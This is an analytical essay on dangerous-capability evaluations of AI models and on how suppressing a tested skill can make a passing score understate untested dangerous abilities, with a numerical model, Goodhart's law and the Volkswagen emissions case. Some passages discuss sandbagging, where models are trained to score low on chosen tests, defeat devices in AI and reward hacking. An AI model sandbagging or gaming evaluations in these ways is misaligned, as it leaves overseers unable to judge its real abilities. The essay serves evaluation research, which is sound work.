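# Suppressing the capabilities that safety tests measure: what a passing score then says about a model's other dangerous abilities

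## Why one test score is taken to say something about other abilities

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would help cause severe harm, such as designing a weapon or breaking into computer systems. The large AI companies run these tests on their language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, and base decisions on the results. A company may release a low-scoring model with ordinary safeguards, but it may have to add expensive protections before releasing a high-scoring one, or not release it at all. Developers can also suppress a capability, which means deliberately making a model worse at it, for instance by keeping documents on the subject out of its training data or by training it further until it loses the skill. The meaning of a low score after suppression depends on what it meant before, and evaluators have always inferred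 more from a score than the test itself covers.

### From a threat to a number

Evaluators cannot test the harmful act itself, so they use a proxy task, a safe and measurable task meant to represent it. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the routine that developers' published safety plans follow for a finished model. Evaluators work out the ways the model could cause harm, design proxy tasks for them, and try to get the model to perform those tasks. If the model succeeds, the developer takes a protective step, such as withholding the model from release. The level of ability that triggers this step is called a capability threshold.

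One proxy for dangerous ability in biology is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a benchmark, or fixed set of scored questions, on hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. A high share of correct answers suggests that the model could help someone make a biological weapon, though the answers themselves are harmless. Cyber tests can measure dangerous abilities more directly. CyberSecEval 2, for example, includes tests in which the model has to exploit buffer overflows, flaws that let an attacker write data past the end of a block of memory.

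Scores on that cyber test also depend heavily on the tester. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) reports that GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows. The figure rose to 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several after Project Naptime gave the same model better scaffolding. Scaffolding is the software that supplies a model with tools and lets it work in steps. Trying to bring out a model's best performance, whether by prompting, tools or further training, is called elicitation. Refusals interfere with elicitation because a model that declines to answer gets the same score as one that doesn't know. Evaluators therefore prefer to use a helpful-only model, a version that hasn't been trained to refuse.

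### What a low score assumes

Evaluators can test a model on a few dozen tasks, perhaps a few hundred, but there is no limit to the harmful things it might do. They need assumptions to draw conclusions about the tasks they didn't test, and Barnett and Thiergart want developers to state and defend these assumptions in public. Evaluators must assume that they have thought of every serious route to harm, that they have adequately elicited the model's abilities, and that each proxy task is valid, meaning that a model that fails it can't do the dangerous task it stands in for.

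A proxy can be valid in this sense even if it is far easier than the real task and some models that pass it are harmless. The safety argument breaks down only when a model fails the proxy but reaches the dangerous result another way. To call a virology quiz a valid proxy is therefore to make the strong claim that nobody could get dangerous help from a model that does badly on it.

Barnett and Thiergart think such claims may be defensible when the concern is people misusing a model, because evaluators then only need to be better than the attackers. They see no way at present to defend the claims when the concern is a model acting on its own, because it might take a route that no human would think of or deliberately do badly on the test.

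Developers also want to know about models they haven't trained yet. They look for precursor capabilities, which are lesser skills that should appear before the dangerous one. They also rely on a safety buffer, a gap between the level that triggers an alarm and the level at which the danger begins. The gap must be wide enough for the next round of tests to take place before a model becomes dangerous. The buffer works only if the precursor is a real prerequisite for the dangerous skill and evaluators track everything that raises ability, including better data and algorithms as well as more computing power. If some third factor produces the precursor and the dangerous skill together, there is no buffer.

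Barnett and Thiergart conclude from cases like the jump from 5% to 71% that evaluations can establish lower bounds on ability but never upper bounds. This is logically right but needs some care in practice, because one badly elicited benchmark shows how large the error can get but gives little indication of how often it gets that large. A low score after serious work by a skilled team is still evidence of limited ability, especially for misuse, where Barnett and Thiergart grant that only the abilities people can draw out of a model count.

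### The general capability factor

Evaluators are comfortable with a small number of tests because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others. The pattern is so strong that a single underlying quantity, the general capability factor, accounts for most of the differences in scores between models.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) computed a single capabilities score for each model from a table of benchmark scores, with one row per model and one column per benchmark. They first rescaled every column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 so that no benchmark counted for more because its scores were more spread out. They then gave each benchmark a weight, choosing the weights that made the variance of the models' weighted sums as large as possible. The squares of the weights had to add up to 1, since otherwise the sums could grow without limit. These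 weights are the first principal component of the table, and a model's weighted sum is its capabilities score. The share of variance explained is the variance of the sums divided by the total variance in the table.

On 12 benchmarks, including tests of school mathematics, medical questions and common sense, the first principal component explained 78.3% of the variance in scores across 27 base models, which are trained only to continue text, and 70.8% across 26 chat models, which are further trained to follow instructions. These percentages mostly reflect the average correlation between benchmarks. If every pair among b benchmarks had the same correlation r, the first component would explain (1 + (b − 1)r)/b of the variance. Ren and colleagues report a mean correlation of 0.675 between the capability benchmarks for chat models. With b = 12, the formula gives 0.70, close to the observed 70.8%.

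They then compared the capabilities score with tests that were not used to compute it, including WMDP. The capabilities score had a rank correlation of 87.5% with accuracy on the hazardous biology questions, 81.1% on chemistry and 86.0% on cyber. (The paper prints these with a minus sign because it counts hazardous knowledge as a loss of safety.) This is the most direct evidence that dangerous knowledge increases with general ability. It also allows a rough estimate of how well a score in one dangerous subject predicts a score in another. If the biology and cyber scores are related only through general ability, the correlation between them should be about 0.875 × 0.860, or 0.75. An evaluator who knew only the biology score could then predict the cyber score with an error about two thirds as large as if they had no score at all.

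The regularity also doesn't cover everything a safety team cares about. Resistance to jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules, fell slightly as capability rose. The factor reflects what models can do, and is a poor guide to how they tend to behave. It also poses a problem for safety buffers, because a quantity that raises most abilities at once is the sort of third factor Barnett and Thiergart had in mind.

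Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, found much the same in 77 base models from 21 families. Their first component explained nearly 80% of the variance and the first three together about 97%, with the second and third weighted towards reasoning and programming. They also used GPT-4's scores on simpler tests, along with the results of weaker models, to correctly predict how well it would do as an agent on multi-step tasks, so they inferred an untested ability from tested ones. They cautioned that the analysis depends heavily on which models and benchmarks are included. Earlier studies had disagreed about the number of factors. Ilić found one that explained 85% of performance on two leaderboards, while Burnell and colleagues needed three to explain 82% on another.

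Part of the common factor may simply be model size. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, took 19 reasoning tasks from a public leaderboard, with a mean correlation of 0.64 between them. After he removed what the number of parameters in each model could predict, the mean fell to 0.48, which is still substantial. In a standard factor analysis, one factor explained 72% of the variance that the tasks shared; in his preferred model, two factors explained 41% and 36%. Kearns attributes the single dominant factor to size. His own comparison suggests that the assumed relationship between ability and score matters at least as much, since the same two-factor split appeared when he left size out and only allowed scores to follow an S-shaped curve as ability grows. Either way, the finding that one factor explains 70 or 80% of the variance is partly a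 product of the statistical method.

### One number per model, and what it leaves out

These studies are from 2024 or use models of about that age. In similar work with newer models, the research organisation Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 15 benchmarks, with 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same field and 0.68 for two in different fields. Scores on a mathematics test and a coding test therefore correlate almost as strongly as scores on two mathematics tests. Epoch AI warns that a wide range of release dates raises these figures, because models several years apart will rank the same way on almost any task. Safety decisions usually concern a new model and its close contemporaries, and the correlation among those may well be weaker.

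Epoch also condenses the scores into a capability index, one number per model fitted to many benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index applies the approach of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) and, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, uses 41 benchmarks. It has to cope with the fact that few models have taken all the same tests. School examiners have a similar problem, and Epoch borrowed their solution, item response theory. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

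expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as capability passes difficulty. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. WeirdML and ARC-AGI, for example, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but ARC-AGI has the steeper slope. A model with a capability of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, and a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, from the scores alone. It then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. A model enters the index only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%, the range in which a benchmark is still useful for comparing models. According to unofficial notes titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses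 an adapted version of the method with mostly internal benchmarks, and its numbers aren't directly comparable with Epoch's.

The formula gives each model only one C, so the index assumes a single dimension and can't prove that only one exists. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* tested this assumption with a principal component analysis of the index's raw data. The first component explained about half the variance, well below the 2024 figures, though the data covered many more benchmarks and had many missing scores to fill in. A second component was of borderline statistical significance. It gave positive weight to agentic tasks and negative weight to visual tasks and very hard mathematics. Claude models clustered at one end of it and OpenAI's models at the other, hence "Claudiness". Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math*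 (2026) found the same pattern using separate indices for software engineering and mathematics. The gap in mathematics may be closing, since the mathematics scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 are both within a point of their general scores.

A point or two is not much, but it bears on why scores move together, for which Epoch AI contrasts two explanations. In a "deep" world, a single ability lies behind all the tasks, and a developer can only raise or lower the whole. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because customers want models that do everything and developers pay for the work on each skill. Benchmark tables look nearly the same in both worlds. Epoch takes the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent one, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and this did not automatically bring advanced mathematical ability with it. AlphaGo,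 an older system, shows that abilities can be separate, since it played Go better than any human and could do nothing else.

The general factor is therefore a pattern observed across models that developers trained in similar ways and for similar ends, and the next model need not fit it. The correlations compare different models, so they can't by themselves show how one model changes when its developer suppresses a single ability.

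### When some tests can certify the rest

In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) study mathematically whether a finite set of tests can establish a whole range of abilities. They define a capability as a property of a model's behaviour over an entire family of tasks, and ask how many queries an evaluator needs to estimate it to within an error ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The evaluator sees only the model's responses and cannot look inside the model or retrain it.

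Suppose first that the evaluator wants to estimate the model's error rate to within ε in each of the family's m environments, where an environment is a probability distribution over test questions. If no structure connects the environments, the number of queries needed can grow in proportion to m/ε², which is hardly better than testing each environment separately. In the proof, each environment has one question of its own, and a coin toss decides whether the model does slightly better or slightly worse than chance on it. Results on the other environments' questions therefore carry no information about that question.

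When environments share questions, the evaluator can draw from one common pool and, for each environment, weight each result by the question's probability in that environment divided by its probability in the pool. This takes on the order of (1 + V) · log(m/δ)/ε² queries, where V, the χ²-radius, measures how badly the best possible pool fits the environment it fits worst. V is 0 when all the environments are identical and m − 1 when no two of them share a question, in which case pooling saves no queries.

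A virology quiz and a hacking exercise share no questions, so this theorem does not justify inferring a model's result on one from its result on the other. That inference requires assuming that the model's abilities are in the usual proportion to each other.

Wu and colleagues prove that testing a model from outside can't, in general, settle rule-like claims, such as that the model never makes a certain kind of mistake. In their proof, they place an unbroken block of failures at random among the possible inputs. There are about 1.1 trillion possible 40-bit inputs, and an evaluator who tried 137 million of them would have at most a one in four chance of hitting a block of 2,001 failures. If the evaluator misses the block, the faulty model and a perfect one will have given exactly the same answers.

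This is a worst-case result, and real models may be easier to check. The proof covers all the functions that a simple circuit of a given size can compute, and narrower classes can be easy to check. Wu and colleagues give the example of parity functions, which compute whether the number of ones in a chosen set of positions is odd. A wrong parity function disagrees with the right one on exactly half of all inputs, so ten random tests would miss the error less than one time in a thousand. The evaluator can certify a parity function because they know in advance how failure on one input relates to failure on others. For language models, the closest thing to such knowledge is the general factor, but the evidence for it comes mostly from models whose developers wanted every score to go up.

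## What happens to that inference when the score decides the outcome

A developer whose model is close to a capability threshold has reason to want its score on that capability to stay low while its other scores rise. Ordinary benchmark gaming aims to raise scores. Ferrara (2026), in *Defeat Devices in AI Systems*, describes how Meta entered a chat model called "Llama-4 Maverick Experimental" on the LMArena leaderboard in April 2025. It briefly ranked second, but the Llama-4 Maverick that Meta released to the public was a different model.

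Customers tend to discover that a score was inflated when the product disappoints them. A score that understates a model's skill at hacking or weapon design disappoints almost nobody, since the model still does everything customers pay for. Few people outside the company have both the means and a reason to check.

Lowering a score can be legitimate. If a developer really removes a model's ability to design pathogens, the model is safer in that respect and its low score is correct. But the score can then mislead evaluators about abilities nobody tested, because they had been judging those partly by the tested one.

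### Five routes to a lower score

The simplest way to suppress a capability is never to train it. If a developer gives its model no practice in finding and exploiting software flaws, the model's actual hacking ability will usually be lower than it could have been. It will seldom be zero, because general training in programming teaches some of the same skills.

Removing data also lowers the ability. If the developer takes virology documents out of the training set, for example, the model doesn't learn from them. It may still work out some of their contents from related material, or use the documents if somebody supplies them later.

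A developer can also edit the trained model through unlearning, which aims to remove a chosen piece of knowledge or skill and leave the rest alone. If the model then scores lower, it may have lost the ability or merely stopped giving the right answers. One check is to train the model further and see whether the ability returns, which is called relearning. If very little training brings it back, most of it was probably still there.

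Training a model to refuse lowers its score without removing the ability, so anyone who gets past the refusal can use it in full. Testing a helpful-only version, which hasn't been trained to refuse, avoids this problem. Barnett and Thiergart note that access to such a version, or permission to train the model further, can also give evaluators an advantage over attackers. Evaluators lose that advantage if the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) leak or the developer publishes them.

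The remaining route is to choose which version of the model or which test to report. Developers save many versions during training and run many tests on them, and picking a favourable result doesn't change what any version can do. Meta's leaderboard entry was an example, though there the aim was a higher score. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* describes how freely developers can choose and interpret biology tests. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on three of four tests, yet OpenAI did not explain why it thought the model lacked dangerous abilities. Google DeepMind reported results from six multiple-choice tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro but gave no human scores for comparison. Developers can also decide what result counts as dangerous after seeing the scores, if they haven't said so beforehand.

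Developers also know in advance what many of the tests look like. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reports that automatically graded question-and-answer benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biorisk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The three most common of these benchmarks were publicly described. Describing them publicly is mostly good practice because it lets outsiders judge what a score means, but it also shows anyone who wants to lower the score what to target.

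### Passing without anyone meaning to deceive

None of these routes requires an intent to mislead. Suppose a model fails a safety test, and the developer's engineers adjust its training and retest it until it passes. They keep whatever change produces a pass, whether it removed the dangerous ability, taught the model to avoid a certain type of question, or only shifted the score by luck.

Among the changes that bring the tested score below the threshold, engineers will reject any that also harm the model's programming or general reasoning, because customers would notice. They will prefer the change that does the least damage to the model's other abilities. An untested dangerous ability usually draws on the same programming and reasoning skills, so a change chosen because it spares them will tend to spare the dangerous ability too.

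Ferrara and *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describe research showing that models can be trained to score low on chosen dangerous-capability tests while their other scores hold steady.

### A numerical model with two abilities

Let M be the ability that evaluators test and U a dangerous ability that they don't. Measure both in standard deviations from the average model, so that 0 is average and 2 is very good. Among untouched models, the expected value of U is βM, where β is the correlation between the two abilities. If β is 0.8, a model that scores 2.0 on the tested ability has an expected 1.6 on the untested one. (The results of Ren and colleagues imply a correlation of about 0.75 between hazardous biology and cyber knowledge, so 0.8 is not far-fetched.)

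Now the developer suppresses the tested ability by an amount d. The untested ability falls by γd, where γ is the carry-over, the drop in U for each unit of drop in M. The new score is M − d, and a reader who knows only this score and the usual correlation makes the following mistake:

inferred U = β(M − d)

expected U = βM − γd

underestimate = (β − γ)d

The inference is therefore correct only if γ equals β, meaning that suppression reduces the untested ability by as much as the relationship between the two abilities across untouched models predicts. Nothing in the procedure ensures this, because β comes from comparing different models and γ from changing a single model.

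Suppose a model has M = 2.0 and the threshold is 1.0. The developer suppresses the tested ability by 1.2, which lowers the score to 0.8, below the threshold. The reader infers that U is about 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. If there was no carry-over, the expected value of U is still 1.60. If γ was 0.4, it is 1.12.

These are averages, and with a correlation of 0.8, individual models scatter around them with a standard deviation of 0.6. If the scatter follows a normal distribution and the untested ability, U, also becomes dangerous at 1.0, a reader who takes the score of 0.8 at face value would put the chance that U is above that level at 27%.

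| Carry-over γ | U inferred from the score | Expected U | Actual chance that U is above 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 1.60 | 84% |
| 0.4 | 0.64 | 1.12 | 58% |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 27% |
| 1.0 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 16% |

In this example, the expected value of U drops below 1.0 only if the carry-over is more than 0.5. The last row roughly shows what would happen if the developer trained a weaker model overall, so that both abilities fell by the same amount. The reader would then overestimate the danger, which is somewhat bad for the developer but is the safer mistake.

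A reader who knows about the suppression can correct for it, but needs both d and γ. The size of the cut, d, is easier to find. The developer could publish the score from before suppression, or outsiders could compare the tested ability with the model's general level. This comparison is possible for the Claude models from Opus 4.7 to Opus 5, whose cyber skill Anthropic held back while their general ability rose. To find γ, somebody has to measure at least a few abilities outside the test, before and after suppression.

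Among other simplifications, the model treats γ as one number, though carry-over is presumably larger for closely related skills than for distant ones. β is probably larger for closely related skills too, so it would take measurements to tell whether the error is worse for close or distant skills. The model also treats the drop in M as a real drop in ability. If the developer only trained refusals or picked a favourable snapshot, the tested ability is still 2.0, and the reader misjudges that ability too.

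Evaluators can easily miss such a breakdown even if they check from time to time whether the tested and untested abilities still correlate. Suppose six models score 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 1.1, 1.4 and 1.7 on both abilities, a perfect correlation. The threshold is 1.0, and the developers of the top three models cut the tested ability to 0.95 without affecting the other. The correlation over all six models is still 0.90, or 0.94 if it is calculated from ranks with the three models tied.

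The correlation of 0.90, which most researchers would take as a sign that the test works well, comes entirely from the difference between weak models and strong ones. The threshold has made the score useless for ranking the three strong models, even though a decision about them depends on it. All three score 0.95, but their untested abilities are 1.1, 1.4 and 1.7. A reader who relies on the old relationship underestimates these abilities by 0.15, 0.45 and 0.75. The error is largest for the most capable model because it needed the largest cut to pass.

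### Goodhart's law with the sign reversed

Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law, usually quoted as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that the law covers, and suppression can involve all four.

The closest match is what they call causal Goodhart, where somebody intervenes in a system and breaks the link between a measure and the thing it stood for. Their plainest example is a teacher who changes the grades in the register. The grades no longer measure learning, although the pupils know as much as before. They call this metric manipulation, and it corresponds to a carry-over of zero. In another example, pupils take two tests whose results correlate, and a teacher trains general test-taking skills, which help on both. The results then correlate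 less, because one of the things that linked them has changed. The counterpart for AI would be a developer that lowers a model's general ability. Both scores would fall, and the relationship between them could also change.

Choosing among snapshots is closer to regressional Goodhart, in which selecting for a measure also selects for its errors. Suppose a developer has five equally able snapshots whose test scores differ only by random noise. On average, the lowest score will be 1.16 standard deviations of noise below the true level, so choosing that snapshot gives the developer a lower score without making the model less able. Extremal Goodhart may also apply. It occurs when a relationship fails outside the range in which it was observed, and models with one deliberately suppressed skill were rare in the data researchers used to estimate β.

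Whether a case counts as adversarial Goodhart depends on who sets the rule. Manheim and Garrabrant give the (possibly legendary) example of British officials in colonial India who paid a reward for dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras to collect it. If a government sets a threshold and a company adjusts its model to stay below it, the government is in much the same position as the officials, and the company as the breeders. If the company set the threshold itself, it is in effect altering its own records, and it misleads its staff and the public.

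Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies of language-model evaluation and safety, point out that each of the four categories requires evidence of its particular mechanism, not just symptoms. A low cyber score alongside high scores elsewhere may result from deliberate suppression, or from the developer spending its effort on other things.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the measure too far is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that which form occurs depends on how common extreme differences between the measure and the goal are. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that this difference is independent of the goal and add a benign form, in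 which the measure gradually stops correlating with the goal among the selected cases but the goal keeps improving.

They prove that the benign form occurs when the goal and the difference follow a joint normal distribution and the goal varies more than the difference does. If one selects only cases in which the measure is above some high level m, the expected value of the goal grows as

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c) × m

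where a is the variance of the goal, b the variance of the difference and c their covariance. This fraction is the covariance of goal and measure divided by the variance of the measure, which is the slope that the numerical model above calls β.

The standard inference still holds under selection. If a company picks a model with a score of 0.8 from a pool of untouched models, the model's expected score on the untested ability is 0.64, just as the reader assumes, because selection has a carry-over equal to β. If a company instead forces a model's score down from 2.0 to 0.8, it reports the same score, but the expected score on the untested ability is 1.60 or 1.12. Majka and El-Mhamdi's theorems concern selection, so they give no reassurance about suppression.

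If the measure is a low danger score and the goal is real safety, zero carry-over corresponds to the weak form. The strong form would need negative carry-over, meaning that the untested ability rises as the tested one falls. Partial carry-over doesn't fit either form well, because the definitions describe what happens as someone pushes the measure to its limit. Any positive carry-over would eventually remove the untested ability if the developer kept suppressing the tested one, but a developer has no reason to continue once the model is below the threshold.

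*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can tell in advance at what point a proxy will break down under optimisation. This argument applies only partly here, because it concerns systems that developers push ever further towards an imperfect objective. With a fixed threshold, one at least knows to suspect scores a little below it, but not how wrong those scores are.

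### Where the saved effort goes

A negative carry-over may sound far-fetched, but an economic model of effort gives a reason to take it seriously. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt a 1991 result by the economists Holmström and Milgrom, who showed that workers with several tasks move their effort towards the ones their employer can measure. In Wang and Huang's version the worker is an AI system with a limited budget of effort to divide among N aspects of quality, of which the evaluation covers only K. Each aspect i has a true value w, and the evaluation rewards the covered ones by an amount r. The system acts as if the value of a covered aspect were

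λr + (1 − λ)w

and that of an uncovered aspect only (1 − λ)w. Here λ is a number between 0 and 1 for how far the evaluation, and not the true value, drives behaviour. Since r is positive, uncovered aspects always lose relative weight, and Wang and Huang prove that they never get more effort than they would under the true values.

A developer deciding how to train a model faces a similar problem, except that a capability threshold penalises a high score, which makes r negative. Suppose four skills are equally valuable to customers, each with w = 1, and one of them is the tested dangerous skill. If λ is 0.5 and r is −0.5, the tested skill has a weight of 0.25 and the other three have 0.5 each. If skill grows with the square root of effort, the developer does best by dividing effort in proportion to the squares of these weights. The tested skill then gets 1/13 of the effort and each of the others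 gets 4/13. Without the test, each skill would get a quarter.

Each untested skill therefore receives about 23% more effort. If one of them is dangerous, holding back the tested skill has made the model slightly better at it. This simple example leaves out the way training one skill improves another, which works in the opposite direction. It applies best when the developer never trains the tested skill and so has computing time and staff to spend on something else. Making a finished model refuse requests or unlearn material doesn't free comparable resources.

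Evaluators could respond by testing more abilities, but Wang and Huang argue that they cannot keep up once models use tools, because combinations of tools create new things to test. If every pair of tools adds one aspect of quality, a system with 10 tools has at least 55 aspects and one with 20 has at least 210. Unless spending on evaluation grows with the square of the number of tools, the share of aspects that evaluators cover falls towards zero. This assumes that results on some combinations don't help predict results on others. For ordinary models, the evidence that scores move together suggests that many of these tests would be redundant, so the covered share may understate what evaluators know. Evaluators can rely on that redundancy much less when a model's skills have been selectively suppressed.

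### Diesel cars in the laboratory and on the road

Car emissions testing is a well-documented precedent. Regulators limit how much nitrogen oxide (NOx), a harmful air pollutant, a car may emit, and for many years they checked this in a laboratory. The car runs through a fixed sequence of speeds on rollers while instruments collect its exhaust. *Real-World Exhaust Emissions from Modern Diesel Cars* (Franco, Posada Sánchez and colleagues, 2014) explains that the test has to be narrow so that results from different cars are comparable. This also allows engineers to meet the limit in the test without necessarily meeting it in normal use.

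Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, put portable instruments on three diesel cars and drove them around California. Two of the cars had also taken the laboratory test, where they emitted 0.022 and 0.016 grams of NOx per kilometre, both within the limit. On the road, the first exceeded the limit by a factor of 15 to 35 and the second by a factor of 5 to 20. Judging from the paper's other figures, the limit was about 0.043 grams per kilometre, so the first car emitted roughly 30 to 70 times its laboratory result. The engines were already warm on the road, which should have lowered their emissions. The third car mostly stayed at or below the limit, except on hilly rural roads, where it emitted about ten times the limit.

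The report did not name the makers, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identified the two high-emitting cars as Volkswagens. On 18 September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued the company a notice of violation. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, software in the cars detected emissions tests and turned the full emission controls on only during those tests. In normal driving the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount.

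American law calls such a component a defeat device. Ferrara applies the term to AI systems and gives three conditions. Some property of the input must distinguish evaluation from ordinary use, the system must behave differently depending on that property without anyone declaring it, and the difference must improve the result on the evaluation's stated criterion. The definition does not require intent, so it also covers behaviour that a model picked up in training without anyone planning it. It does not cover a model that has lost the tested skill, because that model does equally badly in the test and in use. An investigator looking for a defeat device would find none in such a model, even if readers of the score were badly mistaken about its other abilities.

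Volkswagen's software is therefore less instructive about suppression without deceit than the road emissions of diesel cars more generally. Franco and colleagues had already combined road measurements for 15 modern diesel cars from six manufacturers, covering 97 trips and more than 140 hours of driving. Average NOx emissions were 7.1 times the limit in Euro 6, the European standard then coming into force. The best car just met the limit and the worst exceeded it by a factor of 25. Much of the NOx came in bursts of a few seconds, usually during ordinary driving, such as going uphill or pulling away from a standstill.

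The British government tested the country's best-selling diesels after the scandal. Air Quality News' *All top diesel cars break real-world emission limits, tests find* reported that none of 37 vehicle types met the laboratory limit on the road. The average was about six times the limit, according to AM Online's *All manufacturers breach NOx levels in real world emissions tests* (2016), and a Peugeot 3008 emitted 1,104 milligrams per kilometre against a limit of 80. The UK government's *Vehicle Market Surveillance Unit programme results 2017* confirms that the testers found no sign that any manufacturer other than Volkswagen used software to recognise the test. Road figures alone can't show whether a car has such software. Besch, Chalagalla and Carder, in *On-Road and Chassis Dynamometer Testing of Light-duty Diesel Passenger Cars*, measured 4 to 8 times the US standard for Jeeps of model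 year 2015 and up to about 25 times for Ram 1500 trucks, and emissions that high are possible with or without it.

Between the Euro 4 and Euro 6 standards, European regulators cut the NOx that diesel cars were allowed to emit in the laboratory test by 68%. Franco and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which emissions on the road rose with the newer standards. This gives a rough idea of the carry-over from laboratory to road, which was around zero or even negative across the industry. Some cars did much better than others, however, and Franco and colleagues concluded that the technology for clean diesels already existed. Makers had little reason to use it fully as long as the laboratory result decided whether they could sell the car.

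Regulators responded by making the test harder to predict. A week after the notice against Volkswagen, EPA wrote to all manufacturers that it was adding evaluations to look for defeat devices. The Auto Channel's *EPA Update on Recent Volkswagen Announcement* (2015) reproduces the letter. The European Commission had started work on road tests for cars before the scandal, and already used road tests to check heavy vehicles in service. When Imperial College London's *Cars under new EU rules produce 4.5x more pollution on average* appeared, European approval tests were about to include real-world driving.

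Road tests work because NOx is the same substance everywhere, and a portable instrument can measure it on any street. Evaluators have no comparable instrument for an AI model's untested abilities. The nearest equivalent is to test skills that the developer did not expect to be tested, preferably using a version of the model without refusals and a serious effort to elicit each skill. Even then, each test covers only the skill it measures.

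## How company safety policies turn scores into decisions

A responsible scaling policy (RSP) is a developer's published rules tying capability thresholds to safeguards. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and its name became the general term. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The companies wrote these rules for themselves and have revised them since. How much a developer gains by suppressing a capability depends on which version of a model it must test, whether a model trained to score below a threshold counts as below it, and what requires the developer to retest.

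### Anthropic's policy, 2023 to 2026

The 2023 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* relied on tests chosen in advance, according to the changelog in version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026. Staff had to repeat the tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, or every three months. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms, so three times the computing power with algorithms three times as efficient counts as a ninefold increase. The policy set aside 1% of compute for elicitation and required a sixfold safety buffer between the alarm and the dangerous level. If a model fell just short of the alarm, its effective compute could increase only fourfold before the next test, which left a 1.5-fold margin below the dangerous level.

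That arithmetic assumes that ability grows steadily with effective compute. This assumption doesn't hold for a suppressed ability that the model still partly has, because a little further training may restore the ability long before effective compute has grown sixfold.

In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the fixed tests with "an affirmative case that models are sufficiently far from Capability Thresholds". It argued that predefined tests could miss new risks or be stricter than the danger justified, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. It also lengthened the interval between full assessments to six months. Anthropic (2026) lists on its policy page where it fell short in the first year. It finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason in steps or taking the best of several attempts.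 In one subject the tests weren't designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic judged that none of this made its models meaningfully less safe.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, allowed the company to deploy a model with its existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away from the existing Capability Thresholds". This rule concerned the abilities a model had, regardless of whether they had been greater earlier in training. A model that had really lost its knowledge of virology would satisfy the rule, but merely refusing to discuss virology would not be enough.

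Anthropic completely rewrote its safety policy in Version 3.0, effective 24 February 2026. It kept the idea of thresholds but separated what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it no longer promises to carry out the industry-wide measures alone. It now publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis between reports if it releases a model it considers "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public.

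Suppressing a model's skills could not affect the 2023 trigger, which depended on the amount of compute used. The 2026 trigger depends on a judgement about capability, which a developer can influence by suppressing some of the model's skills. The regular Risk Reports limit this problem because they cover every publicly deployed model, whatever its scores.

### OpenAI's two scores, and then one

OpenAI's 2023 framework rated each model before and after mitigation as Low, Medium, High or Critical in four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Staff had to test versions fine-tuned to bring out dangerous abilities, and repeat the tests at least every time effective compute doubled. If the rating after mitigation was High, OpenAI would not deploy the model until further mitigation lowered the rating to Medium. If it was Critical,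 OpenAI would stop developing the model until the rating fell to High. If the rating before mitigation was High, OpenAI had to protect the model's weights better against theft.

Under the 2023 framework, mitigations such as training down could therefore bring a model below the threshold for deployment, but its earlier rating still determined the security it needed. The model in the numerical example scored 2.0 before suppression and 0.8 after it, against a threshold of 1.0. OpenAI would have had to guard its weights as those of a High model but could have released it as a Medium one. This only works if there is an earlier version to test. If the developer filters the training data or never trains the skill, the only score is the low one.

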